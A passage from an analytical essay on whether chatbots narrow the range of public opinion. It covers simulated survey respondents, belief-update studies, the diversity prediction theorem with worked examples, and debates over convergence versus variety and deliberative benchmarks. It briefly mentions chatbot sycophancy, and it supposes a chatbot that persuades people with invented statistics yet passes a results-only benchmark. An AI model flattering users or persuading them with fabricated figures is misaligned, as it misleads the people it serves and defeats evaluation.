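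Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each simulated person stable quirks, such as being more liberal on taxes than most people who share their politics. With one model, the rate of switching sides fell to 7.4 percent, close to the human figure, but with another it fell to 0.4 percent, far below it. The method also adjusts the answers to match published survey results, overall and by party, so it doesn't predict how opinion is divided on a question nobody has surveyed.

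A language model may not be the best tool for reproducing a survey. Bang and colleagues report that *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found that a Gaussian copula did as well as the best simulated respondents. A copula is a statistical formula that generates answers with the same distribution on each question, and the same correlations between questions, as the real data. It needs the human survey data first, and a forecast of future opinion has to be made before those data exist.

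### Simulated changes of mind

Simulated people also need to change their opinions realistically, as well as hold realistic ones. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments about a basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. Six language models then predicted how each person's opinion would change.

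When the models were given a person's actual starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic bias in the direction of their predictions. But they predicted more frequent, and usually smaller, changes of opinion than actually occurred. Most models also predicted too many neutral opinions and too few extreme ones.

All six models failed without the real starting opinions. This makes long simulations especially doubtful, because each round after the first starts from opinions the previous round produced. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which opinions move steadily further from anything real people would hold.

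Real changes in opinion may be concentrated in part of the population. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after each message from a persuasive chatbot. They divided 84 people into two groups by how their opinions developed. One group moved about 4 points on a 100-point scale and the other about 44, so the average of roughly 23 describes neither group. But the method always produces as many groups as researchers request, so the result doesn't prove that there are two distinct kinds of people.

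Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person whose related beliefs are linked by explicit probabilities. It scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary language model. Another language model gave these scores, so they are weak evidence that a population of these simulated people would have a realistic spread of beliefs.

Errors in the size of an effect also grow with repetition. In an experiment on how the presentation of political issues affects opinion, real people's views on the issue presented shifted by an average of 0.10 SDs. One model's simulated people shifted by 0.64 SDs, although the pattern of effects across issues was close to the human one. If a simulation of chatbot use made a similar sixfold error, each simulated use would close 12 percent of the distance instead of 2 percent. Fifty uses would then leave 0.2 percent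 of the spread instead of 36 percent.

### Which uses survive?

Simulation is still useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies. For example, a forecast based on the arithmetic of repeated use depends heavily on how quickly effects fade, and the lock-in model's result depends heavily on trust staying constant as the population grows. Researchers can also simulate data with a known change in spread and check whether their planned analysis would detect it.

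Simulated respondents have narrower uses. Suchecki and Florès recommend them for testing questionnaires, exploring the likely direction of a result and comparing broad groups, but not for studying differences within a group. They can't supply the missing measurement of spread, because their errors include misrepresenting how much people's answers vary.

A more credible forecast would start from real people's opinions and use changes measured over several conversations, including how much each change had faded by the next conversation. Researchers could then simulate the next few months, survey the same people again afterward, and compare the predicted spread of opinions with the actual one before extending the forecast to years.

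## When is a narrower range of beliefs a loss?

A narrower range of beliefs can be a gain or a loss, because the SD falls both when people give up a mistake and when they all adopt the same one. To judge the change, we need to know what kind of question people were asking. Some questions have a known answer, such as whether two medicines are safe together. Others depend on values, such as how much income a society should redistribute. Still others are open, such as how to store electricity cheaply for months, and researchers benefit from trying several approaches at once. Political disputes often mix these kinds of question. An argument about the minimum wage is partly about how many jobs a rise would eliminate and partly about how to weigh those jobs against higher pay for other workers.

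Variety in beliefs is least valuable when the correct answer is known. In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, Kotran (2026) asked Claude which of four cold medicines suited someone taking three prescription drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. An emergency physician thought the answer sounded reasonable. If a million patients replaced their guesses with a correct answer like this, their beliefs would narrow and nobody would be worse off.

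### Better individuals, worse crowd

Each of those patients acts on their own belief. Societies also act on combined judgments, such as election results and market prices, and a combined judgment can get worse while the individual ones improve. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page made well known, links the two. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, states it as

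crowd error = average individual error − diversity

or, in symbols,

(c − q)² = average of (sᵢ − q)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

where q is the true value, sᵢ is person i's estimate and c is the average estimate. Diversity here means the variance of the estimates.

Suppose the true value is 10, and four people make estimates before and after consulting the same model:

| | Estimates | Average individual error | Variance | Crowd error |
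|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| After | 11, 12, 12, 13 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

If the people are listed in the same order both times, nobody's estimate got worse. The first person is now off by 1 instead of 6, the last is off by 3 instead of 6, and the other two are still off by 2. But the average, which was exactly right, is now 2 too high because all four people guess too high. Before, two guessed too low and two too high, so their errors cancelled.

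The harm came from the model's own error, which pulled the crowd's average away from the truth. The lost variance did no harm by itself, because the crowd's error depends only on the average. If everyone had instead moved halfway to the true value of 10, their estimates would be 7, 9, 11 and 13. The variance would have fallen from 20 to 5, and the average would still be exactly right.

A model can therefore be accurate enough to improve individual estimates but not the crowd's average. If all four people adopted the model's answer, their average individual error would fall as long as that answer was within about 4.5 of the truth. The crowd's average would improve only if the model's answer was closer to the truth than that average had been. Here the average was already exactly right, so it could not improve. If the crowd had instead guessed 14, 16, 18 and 20, its average would have been 7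 too high, and moving to the estimates in the second row would have cut its squared error from 49 to 4.

Romaniega (2023) objects to citing the theorem as proof that variety makes crowds accurate, as people sometimes do, because more diversity guarantees a smaller error only if ability stays the same. Adding wild guesses, for example, raises both the variance and the average individual error. According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the theorem guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average individual squared error. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* treats the theorem as a rearranged standard statistical formula that gives little guidance on whether people should converge.

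Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked people to guess the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. The average was more accurate than most individual estimates in all three experiments, but the crowd's error was not significantly smaller when estimates varied more. This counts against the popular reading of the diversity prediction theorem, that more varied estimates make a crowd more accurate. It can't contradict the theorem itself, although they present it as a disagreement, because the theorem is an identity. Page's book *The Difference* makes individual competence a key condition for the benefits of diversity, as Econlib (2008) points out.

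### Looking at different things

Variety helps more reliably when people notice different parts of a problem. Suppose five factors are each equally likely to be good or bad, and an outcome is good if at least three of them are. Someone who predicts the outcome from a single factor will be right 69 percent of the time. If five people each use a different factor, their majority vote is always right. Suppose instead that all five follow a chatbot that considers only three of the factors. Each person is then right 81 percent of the time, and so is the vote. Again, individuals have become more accurate but the group has become less accurate. The loss would disappear if the chatbot considered all five factors, and on many subjects a chatbot does consider more than any one of its users would.

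Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated a larger version in which people could change which factors they watched. Some learned alone, while others could copy anyone who was earning more. Copying made the majority vote less accurate. Paying people more for being right when others were wrong made it more accurate. Crowds were most accurate when people received those payments and learned alone, although these crowds had the least accurate individuals. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because copying in the simulation spreads one person's method, whereas a chatbot is trained on the writing of very many people.

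Variety matters even more when only one attempt needs to succeed. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment. One approach has a 30 percent chance of working, and nine others each have an independent 15 percent chance. If a chatbot steers every laboratory to the most promising approach, the chance of finding a treatment is 30 percent. If each laboratory tries a different approach, the chance is 84 percent, even though nine of the laboratories are each half as likely to succeed. Overcoming Bias' *When Differences Make A Difference* makes a similar point about teams, which may benefit from including some less able people who bring different tools.

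The ten laboratories need to try different approaches. They could divide these up even if they all agreed on which was most likely to work. But in practice few people spend years on an idea they expect to fail, so some disagreement about which will work helps.

### The case for convergence

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots are returning influence to experts after social media weakened it. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too vast for citizens to understand firsthand, and wanted the bureaus to assemble the facts for them. Williams thinks chatbots can do this better than human experts because they answer each person's questions patiently and without condescension.

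Williams also doubts that the variety on social media does most people much good, writing that it has supplied very high-quality information to the very small minority who seek it out (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes media that make people's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from media that make them converge, such as American network television. Matthews puts chatbots in the second group. One example concerns an immigration agent's fatal shooting of a driver in Minneapolis. Elon Musk said the driver had tried to run people over, but Grok, his own company's chatbot, told users who asked that she had not. Matthews reports that other companies' models gave similar answers.

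Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that companies have a commercial reason to make their models accurate. Law firms and banks won't pay for a model that gets facts wrong, and it is hard to build one that is accurate at work but biased in private conversation. The article also describes a study of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests made on X to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. The two agreed in a majority of cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, since they tend to share errors. It is more reassuring that Grok, when accessed through its developer interface, agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

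Some writers doubt that chatbots push people towards expert opinion. Brady and Finkel call the argument seductive but reject it in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. Matthews is unsure, mainly because of sycophancy.

Even if chatbots have this effect, the theorem implies that it improves the public's combined judgment only where experts are closer to the truth than the public's average. That is a safe assumption for vaccine safety, but much less so for, say, the state of the economy in ten years. Williams concedes that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of views. Vox raises the worry that experts' honest mistakes could become harder to detect or correct.

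### The case for variety

Sourati and colleagues start from John Stuart Mill's argument that people can approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing "persons of every variety of opinion". They also worry about losing different ways of reasoning. For example, Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by taxonomic category. A population that learned to reason from one model could lose one of these habits without adopting any false beliefs.

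They concede that variety has costs, because people who think and speak very differently find it harder to communicate and coordinate. A standard language can even reduce bias against people who speak a dialect.

One of their main claims goes further than its source. They write that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals, and cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. That paper offers a theorem and simulations, and the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that for every imperfect solution, somebody in the pool of problem solvers can improve on it. It also makes the pool so large that the top performers are all copies of the single best solver. These copies get stuck at the same point, while a big enough random group includes somebody who can get past it. The theorem therefore compares a varied group with what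 amounts to one person. Romaniega criticizes arguments that misuse these assumptions.

Mill's argument doesn't depend on that theorem, and a chatbot could serve his purpose by explaining the best arguments for a position to people who would never meet anyone who holds it. The range of people's opinions might then narrow even as they heard a wider range of arguments. But in *On Liberty*, Mill insisted that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, because a teacher's summary doesn't do those arguments justice.

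### Judging the process

Accuracy can't settle questions of value, because there is no true q to put into the formula. We can instead ask whether people changed their minds in a legitimate way. Deliberative polling offers one standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens before and after the briefings, small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts described earlier.

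Hewitt and colleagues based *DeliberationBench* on the idea that people who disagree about where opinion should move may still agree on a fair way to move it. They worry that a chatbot might favour one political side, move people regardless of the truth, or bypass their judgment. They argue that deliberative polls reduce all three risks because talking with people who disagree isn't tied to any party, the materials and experts supply facts that participants lacked, and people who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they endorse. If a chatbot moves average opinion in the same direction as the polls did, as the tested models tended to, they count that as preliminary evidence that its influence is acceptable.

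They accept several objections to this standard. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, so people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share it, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed within a few years.

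A chatbot might also inform people better than a poll did, in which case it should not be scored lower for producing a different result. The paper recommends investigating each large difference and being especially concerned about any that benefits the model's developer. It advises against using the benchmark as a training target.

Another weakness of the benchmark as a test of process is that it compares only results. A chatbot that persuaded people with invented statistics would pass if average support moved in the right direction. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots and polls may change minds through very different mechanisms. Checking the process would require reading the conversations to see whether the chatbot's claims were true and whether it raised the main objections to its user's view.

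Other writers question how far deliberation should serve as the model for democracy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes accounts that replace "the jostle of politics" with cool reasoning and idealize the rational, well-educated citizen. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that parts of the democratic process have value beyond their results and should not be automated. If neighbours who used to argue with each other consult a chatbot instead, something may be lost even if the spread of their opinions stays the same.

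### What to report beside the spread

An evaluator who finds a change in spread should also report accuracy wherever it can be checked, giving both the average individual error and the error of the group's average answer. In the four-person example, the average individual error fell from 20 to 4.5, even though the group's average answer became less accurate. Forecasts are good test questions because nobody knows the answers when the questions are asked, but everyone can check them later. Agreement with experts is a weaker test because any mistake the model shares with them would count as accuracy.

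The evaluator should also report which groups moved. In the made-up population with half at 3 and half at 7, the SD falls from 2 to 1 if both groups move one point inwards. It also falls to 1 if only the people at 3 move, to 5. The evidence may justify a one-sided change on a factual question, but on a question of value, such a change is a reason to check whether the model gave more space to one side's arguments.

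The SD doesn't show whether minority positions survived, either. Suppose 95 percent of people are at 6 and 5 percent are at 1. If half of the minority joins the majority, the SD falls by 28 percent. It falls by the same amount if everyone moves 28 percent closer to the average, but then the minority stays the same size and only moves from 1 to about 2.3. Reporting the share of people at each position, with and without the model, would distinguish these cases. But detecting a fall in the minority's share from 5 to 2.5 percent takes about 900 people per group, and a fall from 5 to 4 percent takes about 6,700.

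The loss of a minority belief is good when the belief is factually wrong. But on other questions, the majority sometimes adopts the minority's view later. Matthews recounts that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later, a broadcaster could say the same things without trouble. No survey in 1961 could have identified which minority views would later be accepted, so an evaluator should report the decline of any minority position on an unsettled question.
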